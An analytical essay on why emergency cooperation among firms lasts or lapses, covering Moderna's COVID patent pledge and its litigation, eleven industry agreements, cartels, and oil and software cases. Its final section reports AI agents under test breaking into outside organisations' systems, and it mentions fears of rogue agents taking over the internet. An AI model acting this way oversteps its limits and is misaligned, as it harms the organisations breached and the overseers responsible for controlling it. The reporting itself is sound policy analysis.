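By early 2022, 85 percent of people in the United Kingdom had received at least two doses of a vaccine, and several rich countries had thrown doses away. On 7 March, in what it called an update, Moderna said it would never enforce its COVID-19 vaccine patents against companies manufacturing for 92 low- and middle-income countries, provided the vaccines were used only there. In other countries, it wrote, "vaccine supply is no longer a barrier to access". It expected companies there to respect its patents and offered them licences on commercially reasonable terms.

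The promise became stronger for the 92 countries because it no longer depended on the pandemic. But few manufacturers there could make mRNA vaccines, so this part of the pledge probably cost Moderna little. The promise no longer applied in the richer countries, where Pfizer and BioNTech earned most of their money.

Moderna began suing Pfizer and BioNTech in August 2022. The Petrie-Flom Center (2024), a health law centre at Harvard, lists cases in the United States, Germany, the United Kingdom, the Netherlands, Ireland and Belgium. Moderna asked for damages on sales made after it updated its pledge in March 2022, and did not try to take the rival vaccine off the market. In England, it reserved the right to argue that the damages should reflect a head start its rivals had gained from earlier sales.

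### Did the pledge give permission?

The English High Court held a separate trial on the pledge in May 2024. Pfizer and BioNTech argued that they had Moderna's permission until 5 May 2023, when the WHO declared the global public health emergency over. The dispute covered nearly 14 months of vaccine sales, and Mr Justice Richards decided it in *Pfizer Inc & Anor v Modernatx Inc* (2024).

Moderna replied that the pledge had never applied to Pfizer and BioNTech. It argued that its patents had not hindered them, because they were already making a vaccine and believed they were using their own technology. Richards rejected this because companies often cannot be sure whether they infringe a patent, and because Moderna had promised not to sue anyone making a vaccine against the pandemic, with no exception for companies that had already started.

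Richards also had to decide whether a promise not to sue amounts to consent, which is a defence under British patent law. He saw no real difference between the two for patents, because a patent is only a right to stop others from using an invention, and the owner can enforce it only by going to court. A car owner, by contrast, might promise not to sue a neighbour for borrowing the car but still not agree to the loan. On Richards's reasoning, Pfizer and BioNTech had Moderna's consent from the day it published the pledge.

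### Three dates for the end of the pandemic

Moderna argued that the pandemic had ended country by country as vaccines became plentiful, which in Britain would have been in July 2021. Richards thought that a pandemic ending one country at a time was a contradiction in terms. A reader of the pledge would also not have expected a good supply of vaccines to mark the end of the pandemic, because nobody knew when Moderna made the pledge whether any vaccine would work well.

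Pfizer and BioNTech's date, 5 May 2023, was 22 months later. It had the advantage of applying worldwide, and Richards preferred it if he had to choose, but Moderna's pledge did not mention the WHO's emergency declaration. He concluded that the phrase "while the pandemic continues" gave no clear end date, although a company that makes and sells vaccines every day needs to know exactly when its permission runs out.

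The case was decided by a date unrelated to the state of the pandemic, 7 March 2022, when Moderna updated its pledge. A lawyer quoted by the firm Mayer Brown (2024) described Moderna as having "unilaterally announced the end of the pandemic" while the WHO still considered it to be under way. Richards, however, did not read the update as a statement that the pandemic was over, and held that Moderna did not need to make one because it had kept the right to change the pledge.

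### Why Moderna could take the promise back

Much of Moderna's October 2020 statement was a standard warning to investors. A 1995 US law protects companies from some shareholder lawsuits over predictions that turn out wrong, as long as the company labels the predictions and adds suitable cautions. Moderna applied this warning to its position on enforcing patents, saying that its statements were "neither promises nor guarantees" and reflected only its current expectations.

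Pfizer and BioNTech argued that the warning was meant for investors. Richards agreed that it was largely boilerplate, but thought that a vaccine maker would still read it and conclude that Moderna might enforce its patents even during the pandemic.

Richards then considered whether the pledge had created a contract under the law of Massachusetts, where Moderna is based. A public offer can become a contract when somebody does what it requires, such as returning a lost watch for a reward. Richards found that Moderna had made no offer, because it had disclaimed any promise. He also found that Pfizer and BioNTech had not accepted one, because they had been making their vaccine for their own reasons. An American legal textbook cited at the trial gives the similar example of someone who returns the watch without meaning to claim the reward.

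Pfizer and BioNTech also argued that, under American federal law, Moderna had waived its rights. Richards thought that a waiver gives up a right for good, whereas Moderna had at most agreed not to use its rights for a while. Even if Moderna had waived its rights, it could take them back until its rivals had changed their plans in reliance on the pledge, and they had not. Moderna also did not have to give its rivals time to adjust, since that duty would have come from a contract.

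Suppose a company relies on a pledge to build a vaccine factory that costs $500 million and earns $200 million a year, and demand will last three years. If the pledge holds, the factory pays for itself in 30 months. If the patent owner instead withdraws the pledge after 17 months and demands half the profit as a royalty, the factory earns only about $442 million before demand ends, and the company loses about $58 million.

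Richards accepted that a pledge open to withdrawal still had some use, because manufacturers could infer from it that Moderna would probably agree to a contract if they asked, and a contract could have fixed the end date. The law firm Pinsent Masons' *Patent judgments highlight ramifications of Covid vaccine pledges* similarly advises companies to keep checking whether they need a licence. But negotiating with each patent owner takes time, and public pledges were meant in large part to save that time.

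The regional court in Düsseldorf also ruled, in March 2025, that Moderna had withdrawn its permission on 7 March 2022. Klos (2025), writing for the legal news service JUVE Patent, reports that Pfizer and BioNTech did not dispute using the patented technology and relied on the pledge as their defence.

### Where the litigation stands

The pledge now matters only where Moderna has a valid patent, and the results on validity differ by country. Most of the European dispute concerns two patents, one on chemically modified mRNA and the other on vaccines against respiratory viruses.

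| Country | Patents | Pledge |
|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Modified-mRNA patent valid and infringed; respiratory vaccine patent invalid | Permission ended on 7 March 2022 |
| Germany | Modified-mRNA patent infringed, with an appeal pending in August 2025 | Permission ended on 7 March 2022 |
| Netherlands | A court cancelled the modified-mRNA patent in 2023; Moderna appealed | Matters only if the patent is restored |
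| United States | Patent board rejected the challenged claims of two patents in March 2025; a third patent remained in the lawsuit | Largely untested |

In August 2025 the Court of Appeal upheld Moderna's win against Pfizer, and on 8 December the UK Supreme Court refused to hear a further appeal (*Pfizer Limited and others (Appellants) v ModernaTX, Inc*, 2025). Moderna can now seek damages in Britain.

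The German court has not yet set an amount. Klos (2025) expected the appeal court there to wait for the European Patent Office, which was due to hear a challenge to the modified-mRNA patent in September 2026. Moderna lost its appeal over the other patent in January 2026 (European Patent Office, *T 0201/24 (Coronavirus vaccine/MODERNA)*, 2026).

American judges have ruled much less on the pledge. The federal court in Massachusetts had paused Moderna's suit by May 2024 during a patent board review, according to Fierce Pharma's *With EU agency's ruling, Moderna tallies a win in vaccine patent war*. That review did not cover the third patent, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring's *USPTO Finds Claims of Two of Moderna’s mRNA Patents Unpatentable*. The suit was still pending at the end of 2025, so an American court could yet disagree with Richards, who had to predict how American judges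 would rule on their own law.

The vaccine makers are meanwhile suing one another over other patents. Moderna's *Commitments and Contingencies*, a note to its accounts, lists claims against it by BioNTech and the British company GSK, among others. GSK settled in November 2026, according to Claims Journal's *GSK, Moderna Settle Patent Dispute Over Moderna COVID, RSV Shots* (2026). That month, Economía Digital's *BioNTech denuncia en Barcelona a Rovi y Moderna por la patente* (2026) reported that BioNTech had sued Moderna and two companies that manufacture for it in Spain. Moderna's pledge never protected it from other companies' patents.

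### What makes a pledge binding

Jorge Contreras, who studies patent pledges, had expected a different result. In a 2022 article for the Petrie-Flom Center, he argued that Moderna's pledge was legally binding because the company had made it voluntarily, in public, through official channels, and could reasonably expect others to rely on it. On this view, the whole industry can rely on a public promise, so a rival need not prove that it changed its plans, and a company that has gained goodwill from a promise should not be free to drop it when it becomes expensive.

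Richards gave more weight to Moderna's disclaimer and to what the two rivals had done. Both approaches have drawbacks. Companies will make fewer public statements of good intentions if courts enforce all of them. But if courts enforce only promises that a rival can show it relied on, the strongest competitors will rarely be able to hold a patent owner to its word, because they develop their own technology with or without a pledge. A small company that had built a factory because of the pledge would have had a better case than Pfizer, but also much more to lose while the courts decided.

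A patent owner can avoid most of this uncertainty by granting a licence, which gives the user a right for a stated time. The Open COVID Pledge, which scientists and lawyers launched in spring 2020, worked this way. Contreras helped set it up, so he is not a neutral judge of it. Early signatories included Amazon, Facebook, Hewlett Packard Enterprise, IBM, Intel, Microsoft and Sandia National Laboratories, which does research for the American government. They agreed to let anyone use their patents and copyrights free of charge to fight COVID-19.

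The organisers drafted a standard licence for signatories to adopt. Its first version granted rights until one year after the WHO declared the pandemic over. It therefore left an outside body to decide when the emergency had ended, and gave users a year to negotiate new terms or stop. Moderna's pledge included neither provision. The trigger was still imperfect, because the WHO had no formal procedure for declaring a pandemic over, although it ended the public health emergency in May 2023.

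A clear trigger can also show that a promise never took effect. In *Winbond*, an American case that Richards discussed, a patent owner offered to put its invention in the public domain if an industry body adopted it as a standard. The body did not adopt it, and the court held in 2001 that the owner had not given up its patent rights.

Despite its better legal drafting, the Open COVID Pledge did not attract the companies whose patents mattered most. Its early signatories mainly sold computers, software and online services, and could share their patents with little harm to their main business. No leading vaccine maker was among them. Users did not have to register or tell the patent owners what they had made, so nobody can count them. There is little public evidence that any important product depended on the pledged patents.

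### A pledge without an emergency

The same problem had already weakened a pledge made outside an emergency. In January 2008 IBM, Nokia, Pitney Bowes and Sony started the Eco-Patent Commons, where companies let anyone use their patents on environmentally friendly technology for free. It eventually offered 248 patents covering 94 inventions and closed in 2016.

Contreras and the economists Bronwyn Hall and Christian Helmers surveyed the participants afterwards and analysed patent data. They found that the commons had not increased the spread of the pledged inventions, and they blamed its failure partly on how it was organised. Users did not have to identify themselves, so a company could not show its own managers that anyone benefited. Patent data can miss firms that used an invention without patenting anything, but the participants had little evidence of such use either.

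The Eco-Patent Commons lasted eight years but achieved little. No crisis had brought its members together, and they had no strong reason to break their pledges because the patents were not worth much to their rivals. Moderna's patents were worth a great deal once the vaccine market was established, which gave it a strong reason to withdraw its pledge.

### Did Moderna keep its word?

Moderna's defenders can point out that it never sought damages for sales made before it changed its policy. It announced the change publicly in March 2022 and did not sue until months later. By then the vaccine shortage that had prompted the pledge was over in rich countries, and Moderna had made the promise permanent for poorer ones. Pfizer and BioNTech had not relied on the pledge for their business, so its withdrawal did not leave them with a factory they would otherwise not have built. Moderna had also warned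 that its position might change.

This defence depends on the pledge's detailed wording. Most people who heard about the pledge would have remembered the sentence about the pandemic continuing, and Richards himself found that the pledge had not expired by its own terms when Moderna withdrew it. Moderna received credit in the press for a commitment tied to the pandemic, although it was legally free to end that commitment at any time.

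The vague end date made withdrawal easier to justify, since it was never clear when withdrawing would be too early. It also counted against Pfizer and BioNTech in court, where Richards took the uncertainty as a further sign that Moderna had made no binding offer. But the disclaimer weakened the pledge more than the vague date did, because it would have let Moderna change its mind even before a fixed date. A similar disclaimer would weaken any company's voluntary commitment, including an AI company's.

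Moderna also lost little by withdrawing, because its rivals had given it nothing in return for the pledge and so had nothing to withhold. The aircraft makers, by contrast, had shared patents with one another, and a member that left their pool could not take back the patents it had already put in. Moderna's remaining reasons to keep its promise were its reputation and the chance that a court would enforce it, and by August 2022 it evidently thought the damages it could win were worth more.

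## What separated the agreements that lasted from those that lapsed

The agreements that lasted longest, unlike Moderna's pledge, had someone who could punish a firm for breaking them and who still wanted to after the emergency had passed.

The table compares eleven agreements. It measures survival from the end of the emergency or, for agreements that followed industrial accidents, from the start of the programme.

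| Agreement and emergency | What firms shared or gave up | Who could punish a defector | Antitrust protection | Survival in form | Survival in substance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft patent pool (First World War) | Patents on aircraft structures, including future ones | The other members, who kept the use of a leaver's patents | Attorney general's approval in 1917, but the government sued in 1972 | 57 years, to 1975 | Yes |
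| Synthetic rubber exchange (loss of Asian rubber, 1942) | Patents and technical data | The government, which owned the plants | The government was a party to the agreements, which ended between 1946 and 1952 | About 10 years, later as research contracts | Very little |
| Penicillin exchange (Second World War) | Production methods | The War Production Board | Temporary wartime law of 1942 | Only free licences to two governments | No |
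| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, INPO (Three Mile Island, 1979) | Staff, incident reports and access to plants | The operators' insurer and the federal regulator | No known exemption | 47 years so far | Yes |
| Responsible Care (Bhopal, 1984) | Compliance with safety and pollution codes | The trade association, which had expelled nobody by 2000 | No known exemption | More than 35 years so far | Weak on pollution, better on accidents |
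| Banks' promises in eastern Europe (2008–09 crisis) | Freedom to withdraw money from five countries | The International Monetary Fund (IMF) and other official lenders | No known exemption | Until the rescue programmes ended; a forum without promises continues | No |
| Bangladesh Accord (Rana Plaza, 2013) | Money for inspections, and freedom to buy from unsafe factories | Trade unions, through arbitration | No known exemption | 13 years so far | Yes |
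| Alliance for Bangladesh Worker Safety (Rana Plaza, 2013) | Money for inspections, and freedom to buy from unsafe factories | The other brands, through exit fees | No known exemption | 5 years | Until 2018 |
| Joint American drug trials (COVID-19) | Drugs and laboratory data | Nobody | No known exemption | Into 2024; a hospital network continues | Not between rival drug makers |
| European drug makers' joint planning (COVID-19) | Forecasts, ingredients and production plans | The European Commission | Letter of April 2020, under a framework withdrawn in October 2022 | Ended with the shortages | No |
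| Moderna's patent pledge (COVID-19) | Enforcement of vaccine patents | Nobody | Not needed, since one firm acted alone | Withdrawn for richer countries during the emergency | No |

Only the aircraft pool, INPO and the Accord clearly survived in substance.

### Continuing danger and the cost of staying

Whether the danger continued explains much of the table. Reactors can still melt down and factory buildings can still collapse, so INPO's members and the Accord's brands still face the danger that brought them together. Drug makers had nothing left to plan jointly once hospitals had enough sedatives. The Alliance fits this explanation badly, because its brands bought from the same industry in the same country as the Accord's but closed their programme after five years. Chemical makers still had to fear another Bhopal, yet Responsible Care members cut pollution no faster than other firms.

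The American aircraft patent pool lasted for decades after the First World War. Firms no longer had to build warplanes in a hurry, but each still needed its rivals' patents. Whether an agreement lasts depends more on the firms' continuing need for what they share than on continuing danger.

Low cost is a weaker explanation. Aircraft makers' dues had fallen to an eighth of 1 percent by 1935, and Responsible Care required so little that members had no reason to leave. But INPO costs each member about $5 million a year on average, plus the time of skilled staff, and it is the oldest agreement in the table still running. Low cost seems to help an organisation survive more than it helps it keep serving its original purpose. The cost of a promise can also rise after a firm makes it, as it did for Moderna once its rivals had large sales.

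### Inspectors, penalties and governments

Inspection helps when firms could otherwise cheat unseen, but it does not give them a reason to stay in an agreement. INPO's teams visit every nuclear station, and an independent chief inspector examined the Accord's factories. Yet when the chemical industry made outside audits compulsory in 2005, researchers found no effect on emissions or accidents. Central banks could see the western banks' exposure in their accounts, but the promises still lapsed. The aircraft makers had no inspectors and hardly needed them, because patents are public.

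A penalty gives rival firms a reason to keep cooperating, though not always for long. The Alliance's exit fees might deter one brand from leaving but could not stop all the brands from closing the programme together. The IMF had much more power over the banks in 2009 than unions have over a clothing brand, but that power ended with its loans. By contrast, the nuclear regulator supervises a reactor for as long as it runs, and the unions' members work in the garment factories every day.

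The aircraft pool is again the exception, since no outsider enforced it and its own terms supplied the penalty.

Governments gave the most help to agreements that ended early. They owned the rubber plants, guaranteed sales of penicillin, backed loans to the banks and paid for the joint drug trials. Most of this help was for the emergency and stopped soon after it. INPO, by contrast, works with a permanent regulator. The Accord has lasted without much help from Bangladesh's government because the unions can enforce the contract abroad. The aircraft pool lasted longest, until a government lawsuit ended it.

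Formal antitrust protection does not predict survival. Governments offered it for cooperation they expected to be brief, so the two tended to end at about the same time without one causing the other. Of the three agreements that survived in substance, two had no known exemption, and the aircraft makers' agreement had an approval that did not bind later officials.

### End dates and the chance to profit alone

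In a repeated game, cooperation weakens before a last round that the players know is coming. The Accord doesn't fit this pattern well, because it has run on contracts of a few years each since 2013 and the unions have used each expiry to demand another. The end dates did reduce membership, since the 2018 and 2021 agreements each began with fewer brands than had belonged to the one before. The Alliance also had a fixed term of five years, but nobody outside it could insist on a second. Moderna's pledge had no end date, yet it lasted less time than either.

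The most damaging failures happened because firms could again profit by acting alone. Penicillin makers moved their effort to antibiotics that each could patent. Rubber companies seem to have saved their best ideas until they could own the plants, and Moderna sued after the vaccine market was established. But this explanation does not fit the Alliance, the joint drug trials or the European production planning, which ended without any firm breaking away to gain an advantage. It only partly fits the banks, since many were short of capital and their home regulators wanted them to hold more.

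The aircraft makers competed for customers throughout the life of the pool, but its terms and their government contracts left them little to gain from leaving.

### A rule that fits most of the cases

No single explanation fits all eleven agreements, but a rule with two conditions fits better. Cooperation survives in substance when the firms still need what the others provide, and when someone who still wants the agreement after the emergency can penalize defection. The aircraft pool, INPO and the Accord meet both conditions. The Alliance and Responsible Care met only the first. Most of the wartime and pandemic agreements met neither once the shortage ended.

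The rubber agreement fits the rule worst. The country still wanted better synthetic rubber after 1945, and the government tried to keep the sharing going, but officials could not see what a company was working on privately. The rule therefore also requires that whoever punishes companies for breaking an agreement can detect when they do.

The operators' fixed fees also gave them little reason to improve the rubber. Streb's *Can Politicians Speed Up Long-Term Technological Change?* found that the German firm I.G. Farben, which sold at fixed prices, improved its efficiency more than American firms whose costs the government covered. This finding concerns efficiency, not sharing, but it suggests that requiring firms to share achieves little if they have no reason to invent.

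### How long cartels last

Economists have studied hundreds of cartels, which gives much firmer numbers than eleven cases can. *What determines cartel success?* compares samples in which the average cartel lasted from 3.7 to 10 years. About half the cartels lasted less than five years, and between 12 and 37 percent lasted more than ten. The longest average came from Japanese export cartels that had the state's active support.

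Suslow's own earlier research, which found the shortest average duration, dated a cartel's end by the event that broke it up or forced its members to restructure it. Researchers who use the date of formal dissolution probably overstate how long cartels work. A British survey also found that firms in some industries had carried out their cartel agreements only partly or not at all, so cartels too can formally survive when their members are not fully cooperating.

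The review also examined what ended 50 cartel episodes in 19 industries. New competitors ended just over a third, and failed bargaining among the members ended about a quarter. Wars and other outside events ended about 15 percent, legal action ended a little over 10 percent, and cheating ended only three of the 50.

Levenstein and Suslow (2010), in *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do*, followed 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had convicted since 1990. They lasted 8.1 years on average, with a median of 7. Almost 80 percent ended with antitrust action, although a member sometimes reported a cartel because it was no longer worth keeping. In 1999 the French company Rhône-Poulenc confessed to fixing the price of methionine, a feed additive. Monsanto had refused to join that cartel, which no longer had much effect on prices. Rhône-Poulenc did not report its methylglucamine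 cartel, whose two members controlled the whole world market for that chemical.

A third of the 81 cartels had a scheme for compensating members whose sales fell short of their agreed share, and these cartels were significantly less likely to break up. Cartels that retaliated against suspected cheats were more likely to collapse. Cheating may explain both the retaliation and the collapse, since members retaliate most where there is most cheating. Suslow had found earlier that cartels with penalties agreed in advance lasted longer. Members can use an agreed penalty to settle a dispute and carry on, as the Accord's brands and unions did after the two arbitrations, whereas a price war hurts all the members.

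Patience matters for cartels, as it does in the repeated game, but it is hard to measure. The 81 cartels were more fragile when a member was close to bankruptcy, but changes in market interest rates had no visible effect on cartels that were otherwise stable. In *Price-Fixing Hits Home*, Levenstein and Suslow later studied more than 500 cartels that the United States prosecuted between 1961 and 2013, and found that break-ups were more likely when real interest rates were high. The larger sample is stronger evidence on this point, but it covers a single country.

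Cartels are an imperfect guide to emergency cooperation for several reasons:

- **Purpose.** A cartel raises its members' profits from the start. A safety agreement usually costs them money, and its benefit is an accident that does not happen, so members may lose interest in it sooner.
- **Enforcement.** Members of an illegal cartel cannot take a defector to court or hire a public inspector, as firms in a lawful agreement can.
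- **Newcomers.** High prices attract new firms to a cartel's market. Safety rules do not attract newcomers in this way, but a newcomer that ignores the rules can undercut the firms that keep them.
- **Missing cases.** Most estimates collected in *Cartel Detection and Duration Worldwide* put the share of cartels that the authorities discover at between 10 and 33 percent. Very short cartels are especially likely to escape notice, which makes the average life look longer than it is.

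A cartel's purpose should make it last longer than a safety agreement, but its lack of legal enforcement should have the opposite effect. The average cartel duration of five to eight years therefore does not predict how long emergency cooperation will last. The finding about new competitors and failed bargaining is more useful, because firms in any agreement have to admit newcomers and adjust the terms as conditions change.

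### Oil companies after Deepwater Horizon

Two cases not used to form the rule offer a modest test of it. On 20 April 2010 the Macondo oil well blew out beneath the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in the Gulf of Mexico, and engineers did not cap it until 15 July. Six days later Chevron, ConocoPhillips, ExxonMobil and Shell promised $1 billion for equipment that could capture oil from a future blowout, according to ConocoPhillips' *New Oil Spill Containment System to Protect Gulf of Mexico* (2010). They formed the Marine Well Containment Company that December. By the end of March 2011 it had ten members with equal shares and votes, according to an industry presentation (Massey 2011).

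An equal split of $1 billion among ten members comes to $100 million each. A company that built the same system alone would pay ten times as much for equipment it hoped never to use.

The firms cannot easily stop paying for containment equipment because they need access to it to drill. According to the offshore regulator, the Bureau of Safety and Environmental Enforcement, a 2010 notice required operators to show that they had this access before they could get a drilling permit. The requirement is now part of a federal regulation, which FindLaw reproduces. Every quarter, operators must test the working parts of a capping stack, the device that shuts off a blown-out well. Twice a year they must also test the stack under pressure in front of an independent witness.

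BSEE also checks that the companies can use the equipment. In May 2023 it ordered two of them, Chevron and Beacon Offshore Energy, to carry out unannounced drills. Each company shipped a capping stack far offshore, lowered it through about 6,000 feet of water, fixed it to a simulated wellhead and put it under pressure (BSEE 2023). Each drill took three to five days, and BSEE initially judged both successful.

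In March 2025 the containment company still had nine members, which did about 70 percent of the deepwater drilling in the American Gulf. It was buying a new system that could collect oil for up to six months while crews drilled relief wells, according to its supplier, W-Industries (2025).

The rule predicts this result, since the danger returns with every deepwater well and the regulator can see a breach and refuse a permit. But the case is an easy test, because the companies save money by sharing and reveal nothing that would help a rival find oil. A member that left would also have to find the same service elsewhere to keep drilling. The case cannot show whether firms would keep a promise that put them at a disadvantage.

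The regulator can also change its requirements. According to Harvard Law School's *Regulatory Tracker*, BSEE proposed in February 2026 to give operators 120 days instead of 90 to begin investigating a failed blowout preventer, the main safety valve on a well. That duty is separate from containment, but companies could cut back on shared equipment if the government stopped requiring it.

### Technology companies after Heartbleed

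In April 2014 a flaw called Heartbleed became public in OpenSSL, the free software that many websites use to encrypt their traffic. Wealthy companies depended on OpenSSL, but the project had very little money. About a dozen of them each pledged $100,000 a year for three years to a new fund, the Core Infrastructure Initiative, according to the Los Angeles Times' *After Heartbleed, tech giants team up to fund open-source projects* (2014). The backers included Amazon, Google and Microsoft, which sell competing cloud services. By 2015 the fund had about $5.5 million in commitments, eWeek (2015) reported.

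The companies still needed the software after the three years, but nobody could punish one that stopped paying. The rule therefore predicts that the cooperation would lapse, and for OpenSSL it did. According to OpenSSL's account of its finances (2023), the fund paid for two full-time workers for three years and a security audit, and the project had always known the funding was short-term. Since 2020 the project's main income has come from selling technical support. By August 2023 it had just over 70 support contracts, which paid for eight full-time consultants, compared with two under the emergency fund.

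The wider effort lasted, which the rule fails to predict. In August 2020 the initiative merged with two similar groups, one founded by GitHub and the other by Google and others, to form the Open Source Security Foundation. The Linux Foundation's *Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF)* (2021) lists courses and security tools that the new body released in its first six months. Five more members joined in the spring of 2026. That March, the foundation announced that leading AI companies had given $12.5 million to it and a related project, Alpha-Omega, according to the Linux Foundation's *OpenSSF Celebrates New Members, No-Cost Tooling, and Project Milestones* (2026). That is more than twice what the original fund had raised by 2015.

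A company may contribute without any threat of penalty if its own share of the benefit is large enough. Suppose another Heartbleed would cost a company $10 million to clean up, and its $100,000 contribution lowers the yearly chance of one by 2 percentage points. The company saves $200,000 a year on average, twice what it pays, whatever the other companies do. This is not a prisoner's dilemma, so nobody has to punish defectors. Smaller contributors, and companies that could repair a flaw cheaply, still have a reason to let others pay.

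### Why the rule may be wrong

Seven explanations, each present or absent, make 128 possible combinations, and eleven agreements can cover at most eleven of them. Several other rules would probably fit as well as this one. The cases are also not fully independent, because three come from the same pandemic, two from the same world war and two from the same building collapse. Deciding who "could punish" a defector takes judgement, and knowing that an agreement lasted makes it easy to see a strong penalty in it.

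Agreements that last are better documented. INPO and the Accord have had years to publish reports and attract researchers, while rivals who shared data for a month and then stopped may have left no record. This makes long cooperation look more common than it is. It may also exaggerate the value of inspectors and penalties, because formal bodies keep records that informal understandings lack.

Firms also choose agreements they expect to keep. A brand that accepts binding arbitration may already intend to make its suppliers repair their buildings, in which case the contract mostly records an existing commitment. If so, adding penalties to a weak agreement would only drive out the members that most need them.

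The history of the Accord gives some reason to doubt that the kind of agreement a firm will accept is fixed. Before Rana Plaza collapsed, the draft agreement had attracted fewer than four companies, but about two years after the collapse, 220 had signed the Accord. Many of these companies were buying from Bangladesh before the disaster and could have signed earlier, but most accepted a penalty only when the deaths were recent.

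## What AI labs have agreed since the break-ins of July 2026

Between July and September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and Google each disclosed that AI agents under test had broken into outside organisations' computer systems. By the end of September, all four had signed a safety accord at the White House, and three were planning a joint standards body. The AI companies have so far accepted no enforceable penalties, whereas the clothing brands accepted theirs within weeks of the Rana Plaza collapse.

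The emergency is not over, so nobody can yet tell whether this cooperation will outlast it. Companies were still reporting new incidents in October, and the first deadlines under the accord fall on 31 December. The evidence so far consists only of the promises and a few months of conduct.

### What the labs shared before the break-ins

The frontier labs, which develop the most capable AI models, already had an industry body, the Frontier Model Forum. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded it in 2023, soon after an earlier round of voluntary safety commitments at the White House. According to Akin's *White House Partners with Industry on AI Commitments*, the Forum's aims include safety research, good practice in developing and releasing models, and sharing information with governments, academics and other companies. In 2025 the members signed an agreement to tell one another about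 threats, security weaknesses and advances in capability specific to frontier AI.

The Frontier Model Forum also works on how to test models. One of its technical reports describes an experiment in which novices act out the steps of a simulated attack, some with a model and some without, so that researchers can measure how much the model helps them.

The Forum was not founded in response to a crisis, so it is not an example of emergency cooperation. But the 2026 incidents suggest that its members could have gained from sharing more. Irregular, a security startup, ran tests for several labs. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that it had reviewed more than 141,000 test runs and found that its models had broken into three organisations. Six days later Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked another company after a mistake in an Irregular test. Irregular said that the Meta case involved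 the test problem Anthropic had already reported (Ortutay, *A timeline of developments in AI safety*, 2026).

Google's model had hacked three companies in May, also during tests run by Irregular. Google confirmed this only on 18 September, after The Wall Street Journal asked about it. Google may have learned of the hacks late, or told the other labs privately. If it knew in May and kept quiet, the other labs lost about two months when they could have been checking their own tests.

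The government had separate arrangements with the labs. In May 2026 the Commerce Department signed agreements to test models from Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). In early August, two weeks after OpenAI disclosed the first break-in, leading companies agreed at the White House to a voluntary framework for government review of frontier models. Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) reported that the administration did not plan to publish the framework, so the public cannot tell which models it covers.

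### From a staff petition to the chief executives

Employees were among the first to ask for a slowdown. In July more than 1,200 staff at leading AI companies signed a petition, "Pacing the Frontier", urging the American government to support an international framework that could slow AI development. Pacing means deliberately limiting how fast companies develop more capable models.

The petition's signers came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta, and wrote that "intense competitive pressure" kept any lab from slowing down alone. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that, according to chief executive Sam Altman, OpenAI helped to shape the petition's wording. The signers were therefore not simply acting against their employers.

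The idea of pacing also predates the break-ins. On 4 June, nearly seven weeks before OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic called for a globally coordinated way to pause development. It said its AI, Claude, was then writing more than 80 percent of its internal code, and warned that AI might soon be able to build its own successors without much human oversight.

Also in July, Demis Hassabis, who co-founded Google DeepMind, proposed an American organisation that would test the most powerful AI systems before their release. He expected industry to provide most of the money, because the organisation would need highly skilled staff and a great deal of computing power.

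Public alarm grew in September, when Jacob Coxon, a researcher, resigned from Anthropic and warned that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. On 12 September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", an essay warning that rogue AI agents could take over the whole internet, perhaps in as little as six months.

The heads of rival labs endorsed Amodei's proposal within nine hours, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX now owns xAI, had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown but wrote that Amodei was right. Altman agreed that the labs needed to pace frontier development. Hassabis called the direction correct but said the details still needed work.

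Endorsing slower development commits a company to nothing until the labs agree how much to slow down and how to measure it. Altman did announce one costly decision that weekend, not to sell OpenAI shares to the public in 2026. He said the company had too much safety work to do and could do it better while private. It may have had other reasons to wait.

OpenAI then went further than its rivals. On 25 September it disclosed that its agents had used several American government websites in unexpected ways, and the next day it paused the training of its most advanced models. On 28 September it delayed a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after its researchers raised safety concerns. A lab that stops training loses time to its competitors, so these decisions are the best evidence of real restraint since the break-ins.

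But OpenAI took these steps alone, just after reporting its own failures. No rival had agreed to pause in return, and OpenAI had not promised its rivals that it would keep its pause going, so it could resume whenever it judged itself ready. Moderna's patent pledge had the same weakness.

### Outside evaluators with offices and badges

Anthropic did make one promise that it said applied at once. In the essay, Amodei proposed that frontier labs give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, access badges and company laptops, so they could watch how a lab handles safety. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for other labs. Altman called it a great idea and said OpenAI would follow, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026).

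Embedded evaluators could see more than the inspectors in most earlier agreements. INPO's full teams visit an American nuclear station for a limited time, with years between visits. An evaluator based at an AI lab could follow a training run from day to day and ask questions before the lab makes a decision. This matters because a model can behave dangerously during development, long before customers use it.

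METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, has already studied both Anthropic and OpenAI. It investigated how OpenAI's agents behaved, reasoned and worked together in the break-in that the company disclosed in July. It also published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research in October 2026. That assessment is relevant to pacing because a lab whose AI does more of its research can develop new models faster.

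Giving evaluators access does not by itself make a company act on what they find, as INPO learned at Peach Bottom. A lab also has good reason to keep some findings secret, since rivals could copy its methods. Nuclear operators keep their inspection reports secret too, but their insurer reads the evaluations and can charge a careless company more. In their promises, the AI labs have not yet named anyone outside the companies who would read an evaluator's full findings and could act on them.

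Evaluators also depend on what employees will tell them, and employees matter more here than in most of the earlier cases. A union representative can see a cracked wall in a garment factory, but few people outside an AI lab can tell whether the lab has weakened a safety test.

### A standards authority without the government

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google were discussing a standards body before Amodei's essay, according to The Information's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Quietly Discussed an AI Safety Standards Body*. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the work on 15 September and traced the idea to Hassabis's July proposal.

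Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are modelling their AI safety group on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private organisation that writes and enforces rules for American brokerage firms. By late September they had tentatively named it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026) reported that they hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

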